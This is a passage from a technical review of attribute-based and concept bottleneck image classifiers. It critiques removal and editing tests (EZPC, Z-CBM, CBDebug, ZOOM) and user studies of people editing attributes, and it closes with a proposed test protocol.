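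A test can also include deliberately wrong edits. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) gives concept bottleneck models both correct and incorrect attribute values. If a model predicts the class from information that bypasses the attributes, neither kind of edit should have much effect. Models whose internal features matched their attributes more closely gained more from correct values and lost more from incorrect ones.

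### EZPC's removal test

Ozdemir and colleagues tested EZPC by removing the attributes that contribute most to a class's score. With aⱼ as the image activation and bₖⱼ as the class activation, the edited score is

new score of class k = old score − Σ aⱼ × bₖⱼ, summed over the n largest contributions

They applied this to 5,000 ImageNet-100 images, using the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

| Attributes removed | Average drop in score | Flip rate |
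|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.0306 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.0816 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.1263 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.2256 | 16.9% |
| 10 random attributes | Close to zero | 1.4% |

Removing the top ten attributes changed 845 predictions, compared with 70 for ten random attributes. Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that the attribute directions are "causally used by CLIP for decision making".

The drops in score are weak evidence for this, because removing terms from a sum lowers it by exactly their total. The figure of 0.2256 is the average total of the ten largest contributions, and it would rise with n even if the attribute names were meaningless.

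The flip rates are more informative, but the random control removes much less of an image's score than the main edit does. The top ten attributes contribute about 0.023 each. On average, only about a tenth of EZPC's attributes contribute more than 0.01, so ten random picks include about one of these. A fairer control would remove ten attributes that contribute nearly as much as the top ten, such as those ranked just below them. If that flipped almost as many predictions, the specific top ten attributes would matter less than the result suggests.

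The result also depends on which classes lose their attributes. The formula gives each class its own top ten, and Ozdemir and colleagues do not specify whether the rival classes also lost theirs in the count of changed predictions. The rival classes probably did, because CLIP's scores for the leading classes usually differ by only a few hundredths, and EZPC learns to reproduce those differences. If the score had dropped by 0.2256 for the predicted class alone, nearly every prediction should have changed.

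Deleting "a vehicle" from the pool removes that attribute from every class. Suppose it contributes 0.030 to the score for "pickup truck" and 0.028 to the score for "bus" (invented numbers). Deleting it reduces the truck's lead by only 0.002, even though it may be the top attribute in the truck's explanation. Ranking attributes by the difference between their contributions to the two leading classes is a better way to find a deletion that will change the answer.

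The flip rate also doesn't show whether predictions got better or worse. EZPC misclassifies about a third of ImageNet-100 images, so some of the 845 flips may have corrected errors. The other 83.1% of predictions stayed the same without their ten leading attributes, as expected when those attributes are only a small part of the calculation.

### From the surrogate to CLIP

All of these flips occurred in EZPC, whose predictions sometimes differ from CLIP's. To make the same edit in CLIP, one can project an attribute's direction out of the image embedding. Let v be that embedding, tₖ the embedding of class k, and d the attribute's direction. EZPC rescales its directions to length 1 during training, so after the projection CLIP's score for class k is

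v · tₖ − (v · d)(d · tₖ)

The second term equals the contribution that EZPC lists for the attribute, so removing one attribute subtracts the same amount from the score in both models. The predictions may still differ because the two models can have different margins between classes.

When ten attributes are edited, EZPC can subtract much more than projection removes from CLIP. If all ten directions were identical, EZPC would subtract the same contribution ten times, while projection would remove it once, because CLIP's embedding contains the direction only once. EZPC's directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.746. If every pair of the ten had that similarity, and all ten fitted the image and the class name equally well, EZPC would subtract 7.7 times as much as projection would.

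The conclusion about CLIP therefore needs another experiment. It would project the ten directions out of CLIP's image embeddings, count how many of CLIP's predictions change, and compare that number with the result of removing ten other directions that have similar contributions. This experiment is unnecessary if EZPC itself will make the decisions, because the removal test already tests EZPC.

### Deletion and insertion in Z-CBM

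In one of two tests of Z-CBM on photographs of birds, Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted the phrases with nonzero weights one after another, starting with the largest weights, the smallest weights, or in random order. Accuracy dropped sharply after a few deletions when they started with the largest weights, but declined slowly and steadily when they started with the smallest.

As in EZPC's test, this result partly follows from how the prediction is calculated. Z-CBM classifies a weighted sum of phrase embeddings, so removing a phrase with a large weight tends to change that sum more than removing one with a small weight. Z-CBM also keeps more than 200 phrases per image, so a loss of accuracy after dozens of deletions does not show that each deleted phrase mattered. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore go too far when they read the slow decline as a sign that all the selected phrases are essential.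 The result would also depend on whether Z-CBM recalculated its weights after a deletion, since near-duplicates could then replace the deleted phrases.

In the second test, Yamaguchi and colleagues added some of the bird's true attributes to the phrases that Z-CBM had selected for a photo, recalculated all the weights with ordinary regression, and classified the photo again. Accuracy rose with the number of attributes added, whether they picked the attributes at random or used a method for choosing the most useful ones.

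The true attributes came from the bird dataset's labels, so the test simulates a user who never makes a mistake. When a user adds "red bill", Z-CBM only makes the phrase available to its regression, which weights it according to how well it helps to rebuild CLIP's image embedding. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck would instead treat the redness of the bill as a fact. If CLIP's embedding represents the bill badly, Z-CBM may give a correct phrase almost no weight, or even a negative one.

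Extra phrases can also help regardless of their meaning, because ordinary regression never fits worse when it has more phrases to combine. Adding the attributes of a different species would be a useful control. If that raised accuracy by a similar amount, the gain from the true attributes could not be attributed to their meaning.

### Edits to the CLIP-free bottleneck

Sammani and colleagues made two edits to their bottleneck, which explains ordinary image classifiers without using CLIP. They collected 140 ImageNet photos, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, to check whether the model used the background to tell the two apart. The first edit set all bird attributes to zero, which should lower accuracy. The second left the bird attributes unchanged and multiplied the others by 0.1, which should raise it.

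Both predictions were right for all five classifiers tested. BEiT-B/16's accuracy was 54.29% before editing, 41.43% with the first edit and 58.57% with the second. Predicting opposite results for two edits is a stricter test than removal alone. But guessing would score 50% on this task, so the original model was barely better than chance, and with the second edit it classified only six more of the 140 photos correctly. Across the five classifiers, the gain was six to nine photos. All five classified the same photos, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across five separate experiments.

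In a second experiment, a language model wrote five attributes for each of ten ImageNet classes, and Sammani and colleagues set the five attributes of each photo's own class to zero. Accuracy fell by about 20 points for every classifier. ResNet-50, for example, fell from 96.8% to 76.0%, so the 45 attributes written for the other nine classes were still enough to identify most of the photos. The researchers did not report a random control, such as setting the five attributes of another class to zero.

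### Corrections from someone who knows the answer

An edit can look more useful than it would be in practice if the experimenter uses the true class to choose it. The classifier in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reads a written caption of the image. Adding the leading attribute of the true class to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong. On flowers, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. The classifier clearly responds to the added words, but choosing them this way requires already knowing the class. Adding the leading attribute of a wrong class would test whether the classifier can be misled just as easily.

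*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares corrections of different quality on a synthetic benchmark about robots. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 83.9% without corrections. With at most one correction per robot, it scored 95.2% if the corrections were perfect, 89.8% if they came from an expert, and 84.7% if they came from a language model.

Even correcting attributes to their true values does not help every model. In the same benchmark, one perfect correction lowered ECBM's accuracy from 86.9% to 83.4%. Corrections had almost no effect on another model, ProbCBM, because it replaces a corrected attribute with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and training had made these two vectors almost identical. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports that, on bird images, replacing predicted attributes with true ones helped one of three models and harmed the other two.

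For each misclassified image, *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lowered the value of the attribute that contributed most to the error, a leading attribute that the labels marked as absent from the image, or, as a control, a random attribute. Lowering a random attribute barely changed the model's confidence. This control is fairer than EZPC's because every attribute's value fell by the same amount. But a random attribute may have little weight in the final layer, so lowering it may still have changed the score less than lowering the others.

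All of these bottlenecks learned to map attributes to classes from training data. Their results show how an edit test can mislead, but not how well edits work in a zero-shot classifier.

### Fruit in unusual colours

Gare and colleagues built a more realistic test of the yellow eggplant problem. They started from a public dataset with 37 classes of fruit and vegetables. They used ChatGPT to sort the classes into nine colours, then combined every colour with every class to get 333 phrases, such as "purple lemon". For each phrase, they collected 20 web images and removed irrelevant ones by hand, which left 6,050 images in total.

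| Prompts | Ordinary test images | Colour variants |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names | 81.02% | 51.25% |
| With selected attributes | 85.63% | 55.09% |

Gare and colleagues attribute CLIP's 30-point drop to colour alone, but the new images also differ in style, and some are sketches or drawings. However, some phrases, such as "green apple", describe ordinary fruit, so accuracy on fruit in unusual colours could be lower than 51.25%.

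The attributes raised accuracy by 4.6 points on ordinary images and by 3.8 on colour variants, so the gap between the two sets grew slightly, from 29.8 to 30.5 points. The attributes improved the classifier in general, but these figures are not evidence that they made it less dependent on colour.

Gare and colleagues also tried editing the lists by hand, for example by replacing "yellow" with "purple" for an unusually coloured lemon. They report small gains that did not close the gap, but give no figures. They describe editing as "not a validated capability" of their method. The effect may be small because the model still associates the word "lemon" in the prompt with yellow.

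### Removal followed by retraining

Deleting an unwanted attribute may not be enough, even in a model that has learned to depend on its attributes. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) give two reasons in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*. The remaining attributes may carry some of the same information, so the unwanted influence survives. Or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted attributes that it never learned to use better ones, and so performs badly without them.

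Their method, CBDebug, starts with a person who marks unwanted attributes, such as "beach" in a bird classifier. It then retrains the model in three steps:

1. **Label.** The model scores every training image for the unwanted attributes, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.
2. **Reweight.** A second classifier learns to distinguish the real pairs of attribute scores and class labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If p is its estimate that a pair is shuffled, the image gets a weight of p / (1 − p). A waterbird on a beach is a typical pair and might have p = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. A waterbird on grass might have p = 0.8 and a weight of 4.
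3. **Augment.** CBDebug mixes pictures of unwanted attributes into some of the low-weight images and keeps their class labels. For example, it may add bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

Retraining on the result makes the background a poor clue to the class. Six people used the method on two kinds of bottleneck, PIP-Net, whose attributes are image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, which uses CLIP to score attributes written as text. The table shows accuracy for the group of images with the lowest accuracy in Waterbirds and in MetaShift, a dataset of objects in different settings.

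| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little and harmed Post-hoc CBM considerably. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is because Post-hoc CBM had only 10 to 30 attributes, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, and so had fewer left to use. Ordinary retraining often led the model to rely on new background attributes. After users had removed the original ones, the retrained model used "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. After CBDebug, the leading attributes described birds, such as "duck-like body" and "orange wings".

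The results vary widely between sessions. The 51.9% for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds has a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and reweighting without augmentation scored slightly higher there, at 55.6%. Edits can also reduce accuracy on other images. When a language model replaced the human users, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on the CelebA portraits from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. CBDebug treats an attribute as unwanted for the whole task, so it cannot remove "yellow" for eggplants and keep it for lemons.

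These experiments used trained bottlenecks, which need labelled images to retrain. A zero-shot classifier that averages a list of attributes has no learned weights between attributes and classes to retrain. The first reason for failure still applies, and a user would have to find and replace the remaining attributes by hand.

### Changing the image instead of the text

Another way to find out whether a classifier relies on colour is to recolour the object in the photo and see whether the answer changes. This tests the original model, without a surrogate or an attribute list.

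*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automates such tests with a method called ZOOM. A user names attributes in words, and CLIP helps translate each into a direction in which an image generator can change a picture. ZOOM then searches for the strength of change that most affects the classifier under test, while trying to keep the picture's true class the same. An attribute's sensitivity score is the average change in the classifier's output probability.

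To check ZOOM, Luo and colleagues trained classifiers with known faults. One learned to judge whether a face looked young, using 20,200 portraits. Nearly all the young people in them had a fringe, and nearly all the others did not. ZOOM correctly gave the fringe the highest sensitivity score. Most of the 34 participants in a study agreed that the changed pictures still belonged to their original class.

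Luo and colleagues tested ZOOM on ordinary trained classifiers. Using it on CLIP would be partly circular, because CLIP helps choose the direction of the change and also checks that the class stays the same. With five facial attributes, 62% of the changed pictures flipped the age classifier's prediction, and adding three more attributes raised this to 91%. These rates come from a search for the most damaging change, so they do not show how often ordinary variation would cause an error.

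An edited picture is useful only if the edit changes the intended property and little else. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks this automatically. After an image editor replaces seagulls with pigeons, for example, a detector and a segmentation model mark the area that should have changed. The picture passes if it changed enough inside this area and very little outside it. In an earlier version, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), the choice of image editor made little difference to the results, but the choice of language model, which wrote the editing instructions and judged the answers, mattered more.

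*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that lets users switch named attributes on and off in a generated picture. The method limits changes to the most relevant regions but preserves correlations between attributes. Preserving them should make the pictures more realistic, but one switch may then change several properties, and users can't tell from the test which of them affected the classifier.

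An image test shows whether a classifier reacts to a visible property. Repeating the test after editing the classifier's attributes would also show whether the edit removed that reaction. For example, a tester could recolour photos of purple eggplants to make them yellow and measure how much more often the classifier predicts "lemon" for the yellow copies than for the originals. The tester would then delete "yellow" and its synonyms from lemon's attribute list and measure this difference again. If the edit works as intended, the difference should shrink more than it does after a random edit of the same size.

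### A test protocol

The following protocol combines the useful parts of these studies. The tester should write down the edit and its expected effect before running the test, because otherwise any changed prediction could be counted as a success.

1. **Measure accuracy without class names.** If it is close to guessing, the attributes carry little information about the class, and editing them is unlikely to give much control. Swapping attributes between classes is a useful second check, since this took away nearly all of PEEB's accuracy.
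2. **Remove near-duplicates together.** To test the influence of colour, delete "yellow", "golden" and similar phrases in one edit, so that no synonym takes over.
3. **Compare with a size-matched random control.** Choose random attributes whose contributions are about as large as those of the attributes under test, and remove them from the same classes. Repeat this with several random sets to see how much the result varies by chance.
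4. **Look for side effects on held-out images.** These should be images that nobody used to choose the edit, and they should include the classes most likely to suffer, such as lemons and limes. Count corrected errors and spoiled answers separately, and report the worst group as well as the average.
5. **Repeat the edit on the original model.** If CLIP will make the decisions, apply the edit to its text prompts or embeddings and count the changes in CLIP's own predictions. If the surrogate will make them, test its accuracy as a classifier in its own right.

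## What happens when people inspect and edit

A program or a researcher chose most of the edits described so far. An ordinary user has to notice the problem, find the attribute behind it and change it correctly, often without knowing the right answer. Several studies have asked people to do this. Nearly all of these studies used bottlenecks trained on images for the classification task, and only one used a general model without further training.

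### Removing attributes after a change of setting

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) recruited 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to repair classifiers that had learned a misleading association. Each classifier used CLIP to score images against attributes, and a trained linear layer predicted the class from those scores. In each of nine scenarios with five classes, the photos of one class differed between training and testing. For example, all the keyboards in the training photos appeared with a cat, but none in the test photos did.

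Participants saw the names of the five classes and the ten attributes with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They could remove any of the ten, and removing an attribute set its weight for that class to zero. They did not learn the model's accuracy until they had finished all nine scenarios. On average, they removed 3.65 attributes and spent 34 seconds per scenario.

The study compared their choices with three alternatives. Random removal took out the same number of attributes, chosen at random from the same ten. Greedy removal took out that number too, but used test results to pick the attributes whose removal helped most. Retraining adjusted the model on photos from the new setting. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues later repeated the experiment in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), and the table shows accuracy in both studies.

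| Edit | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 82.2% |
| Random removal | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| Removal by participants | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Greedy removal | 74.0% | 74.7% |
| Retraining | 82.4% | – |

In the original study, participants' edits raised accuracy by 9.9 points, which was more than 80% of the gain from greedy removal and about half of the gain from retraining. Removing attributes at random lowered accuracy slightly, so the choice of attributes mattered. All 30 participants raised the average accuracy over the nine scenarios, but only eight raised accuracy in every scenario.

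However, the instructions gave participants a good deal of help by naming the affected class and telling them to remove attributes that might stop the model from working in new settings. In practice, a user would first have to discover that keyboards were the problem. The figures also cover only the affected class, so they do not show whether the edits caused errors in the other four classes.

In the replication, every kind of removal lowered accuracy, and participants did no better than chance, possibly because the replicated models had little left to repair. Before editing, they were already about as accurate as the original models were after retraining. Furby and colleagues cite the replication as if it had confirmed the original result, but Midavaine and colleagues list model editing as the one main claim they could not reproduce.

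Both teams also ran a version without participants, in which they removed the attribute known to cause the problem, such as "dog" for tables photographed with dogs. In the original study, this raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Accuracy rose further, to 75.0%, when the researchers also scaled up the remaining positive weights to keep their total the same. For example, if the weights were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, removing the first would change the other two to 0.5 each. Rescaling helps because deleting a large weight can otherwise lower the class's score relative to other classes. In the replication, removing the known cause changed accuracy only from 86.37% to 86.39%, so even a user who knew exactly which attribute to remove would have gained almost nothing.

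### Correcting the attributes of one image

Furby and colleagues studied people who could correct a bottleneck's attribute values for each case. Their paper reports two studies. Its preprint and conference proceedings versions describe the same participants and experiments, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The first study involved 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each labelled ten photographs as melanoma, a skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's answer and its values for 22 clinical attributes, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change any value with a slider. One of the two groups also saw heat maps of the image. The seven people who made corrections were right 78.6% of the time, and the five who made none were right 78.0% of the time. Everyone had both the model and the sliders, so the study cannot show whether either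 helped.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The model used attributes of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand, to predict the best move. Furby and colleagues made one model less accurate by training it on cards with a partly different design. They divided the players into eight groups by model and display. The table shows how often players in the groups without heat maps chose the best move.

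| Display | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and attributes | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable attributes, players who made edits | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable attributes, players who made none | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Showing players the attributes significantly improved their play, but editing the attributes did not. Edits may have helped with the less accurate model, which had more errors to correct. The groups are too small to be sure, because each display had about 13 players per model and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit the attributes did.

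On moves where players changed an attribute, their agreement with the model rose from 76.7% for its first answer to 83.3% for its last. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust, but it can also rise without any increase in trust if players adjust the attributes until the model recommends the move they already had in mind.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger experiment with better controls. They analysed answers from 705 people recruited through Prolific. In one study, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photos of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items, which the researchers chose so that the model was right about eight of them.

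The model used six attributes in each study. For sparrows, these included "striped chest" and "white throat", and for emails they included "time pressure" and "reply request". Participants with editable attributes could switch any of the six on or off and see the model's new answer. The table shows the participants' own accuracy.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
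| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and attributes | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable attributes | 83% | 83% |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, with no significant difference between the three. On sparrows, only the two displays with attributes were significantly better than no support, and neither was significantly better than showing only the model's answer. Being able to edit added at most one point over just seeing the attributes. The best groups were only three points more accurate than the model by itself, which scored 80% by design.

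Editing looks more useful among the people who did it. For sparrows, participants were right on 88% of the photos where they changed an attribute and on 79% of the others. Excluding the participants who could edit but never did, about a third of the group, raises its accuracy to 86%, which is just significantly higher than the 79% for the model's answer alone (p = 0.049). People who chose to edit may also have been more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding participants who never edited made no such difference for emails. The comparison of whole groups is still stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a display but let them choose whether to edit.

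### Refining a definition with a language model

In the system that Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agile Deliberation*, people edit the definition of a category instead of the attributes of an image. It is meant for categories whose limits are a matter of opinion, such as "healthy food", and works as follows:

1. A language model splits the idea into subcategories, such as fresh fruit and fried fast food. The user looks at example photos and decides which to include or exclude.
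2. The system finds a batch of borderline photos that share one difficulty, such as salads with a creamy dressing.
3. The user labels these photos and, where the classifier disagrees, can explain why in a sentence.
4. A language model writes several revised definitions. The system keeps the one that best reproduces all the user's labels so far, then returns to step 2.

The classifier is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general multimodal model that receives the definition as a prompt. Its weights don't change. It starts as a zero-shot classifier, but the user's labels later help choose the prompt.

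Nine people without professional experience of content moderation each took part in two 90-minute sessions. They used Agile Deliberation in one session, and in the other they looked for difficult photos with a search engine and rewrote the prompt by hand. Each person worked on a different category in each session, either "healthy food" or "paid to play", which covers images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. They then labelled 200 new images. The table gives F1 scores for how well the classifier matched those labels.

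| Category and method | Original description | Expanded automatically | After the user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Agile Deliberation improved on the original description by about 0.1 for both categories. Its advantage over editing by hand is harder to measure, because each row averages only four or five people. The group that defined healthy food by hand also started at 0.82, presumably because their idea of it was close to the model's, so they had little room to improve. For "paid to play", Agile Deliberation improved the score by 0.11 and editing by hand improved it by 0.08.

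The scores measure agreement with each participant's own view, which may have changed during the session. The original description could not reflect distinctions that a participant made only after seeing the borderline photos. Part of the gain may therefore come from participants settling their views and adding them to the prompt. That is useful, but it differs from correcting a classifier's error, such as misclassifying an eggplant.

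Participants found that Agile Deliberation took less effort, and all nine preferred it. Those working by hand tried an average of 7.3 searches and often kept returning to one type of difficult case, such as healthy food served with fried food. One participant said it was hard to think of searches that would contradict their own definition. A person who edits an attribute list without seeing test images probably has the same problem.

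### Raising and lowering weights

*InFiConD* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface for adjusting how strongly each attribute counts towards a class. The underlying linear model uses 584 attributes, detected with CLIP's help, and is trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model. For each class, the user sees the ten most influential attributes with sample images, and charts of how accuracy is predicted to change with each weight. The user marks attributes to raise or lower, and the system then changes the weights and briefly retrains the model.

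Ten graduate students in computer science edited the linear model to improve the classes "bicycle" and "TV monitor". All ten made it better than its teacher on both. They needed an average of 4.5 rounds of edits for bicycles and 2.5 for monitors, and average precision, which measures how well the model ranks the right images first, rose by about two points each time.

This success rate is weak evidence that the participants' judgement helped. A task ended only when the participant had beaten the teacher, the interface displayed the score after every round, and the charts indicated which changes would work. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't rule out that a program following the charts might have done as well, or that retraining without edits might have produced some of the gain. The study does show that people could understand the attributes and operate the controls within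 a session of about 30 minutes.

### Why the results differ

The results differed partly because the tasks required different knowledge. Removing "cat" from a keyboard classifier takes only common sense. Most people cannot name a Le Conte's sparrow, but they can see whether its chest is striped, so the sparrow task needed little knowledge of the species. Whether an email creates "time pressure" is a matter of judgement, and edits did not improve accuracy in that task. Bogani and colleagues conclude that editing works best when the class is hard to judge but the attributes are easy to check.

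People also have their own ideas about which attributes should matter. In a preliminary study for *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) had 14 students write rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning over more accurate suggested rules. In the main study, with 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them. These tasks did not involve images, but people's preference for their own reasoning could affect image classifiers too. A user may delete an attribute that looks irrelevant but helps the model, much as Barker and colleagues' participants overlooked the colour under a bird's tail.

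Mistaken edits can cancel out correct ones. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the attribute values that were wrong and 5% of those that were right. At these rates, if a model got 90 of 100 values right and people kept all their changes, they would correct about three values and spoil four or five. Editing would make the list more accurate only if more than about 13% of the values were wrong at the start. For emails, where people changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones, the threshold is about 29%. This may be one reason edits seemed to help blackjack players only with the less accurate model.

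Simulated corrections, which use the true values, avoid this problem. *NeRD* (2026) calls its experiment on skin images "clinician intervention", but the corrections came from the dataset's labels and covered only misdiagnosed images. They raised accuracy from 80.76% to 85.82%. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), correcting 18 attributes from expert labels raised accuracy by 8.8 points, while deliberately wrong values made the diagnoses worse. The gains in both papers are an upper estimate of what a careful expert could achieve.

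Longer lists of attributes give people more to check and more chances to make errors. Bogani and colleagues limited their model to six attributes for this reason, but about a third of participants still changed nothing. The pruning study and InFiConD displayed the ten most influential attributes. This works if a few attributes dominate the decision, but not in EZPC, where even removing the top ten usually left the answer unchanged.

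Finally, a plausible list of attributes can make people accept a wrong answer. The dermatologists who made no corrections agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the photographs. In the sparrow study, the overall figures imply that people without support correctly identified roughly two thirds of the photos that the model misclassified, compared with 60% for people with editable attributes. The difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that the attributes protected people from the model's errors. Attributes offered some protection on emails, where people who saw fixed attributes were right on 68% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer.

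Using the controls may make people more sceptical. In both of Bogani and colleagues' studies, participants who edited attributes were less inclined to say that the system could outperform a novice than participants who saw only its answer. That could be a reasonable response to seeing its mistakes. Misleading attribute names are harder to notice. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman and colleagues, 2025) found that many automatically assigned names did not match what the model had detected. Participants rated the names from an improved method as more interpretable, but these ratings do not show whether people would catch more of the model's errors.

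### From trained bottlenecks to zero-shot classifiers

Only Agile Deliberation used a model with no layers trained on images for the task. That model processes a whole definition at once and does not produce a separate score for each attribute that a user could inspect or correct. The models all had layers trained on task images in the pruning study, its replication, the two studies by Furby and colleagues, the two by Bogani and colleagues, and InFiConD, as did the models that six people edited with CBDebug.

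The findings about people probably carry over to zero-shot classifiers, so users of a CLIP attribute list are also likely to skip edits, introduce errors and trust a list that sounds right. Their task may even be harder. In Bogani and colleagues' interface, an attribute was either present or absent, and the researchers had checked by hand that all six attributes were visible in every sparrow photo. CLIP's attribute scores are harder to confirm or reject because they have no fixed value for "absent".

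The gains in accuracy are less likely to carry over to zero-shot classifiers. A trained layer weights each attribute by how well it separated the classes in the training images, so removing a heavily weighted attribute can have a large effect. When a zero-shot classifier's prompts contain the class name, its scores depend mostly on the name, so even a well-chosen edit to the attributes may change little. The pruning study and InFiConD are closest to this setting because their attributes also depend on CLIP, but their linear layers don't receive the class name alongside each attribute.

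None of these studies had participants edit the attribute lists of a zero-shot CLIP classifier. The nearest evidence comes from Menon and Vondrick and from Gare and colleagues, who edited their own lists. Bogani and colleagues' design would suit such an experiment if it added a group that edits a list of randomly chosen attributes.
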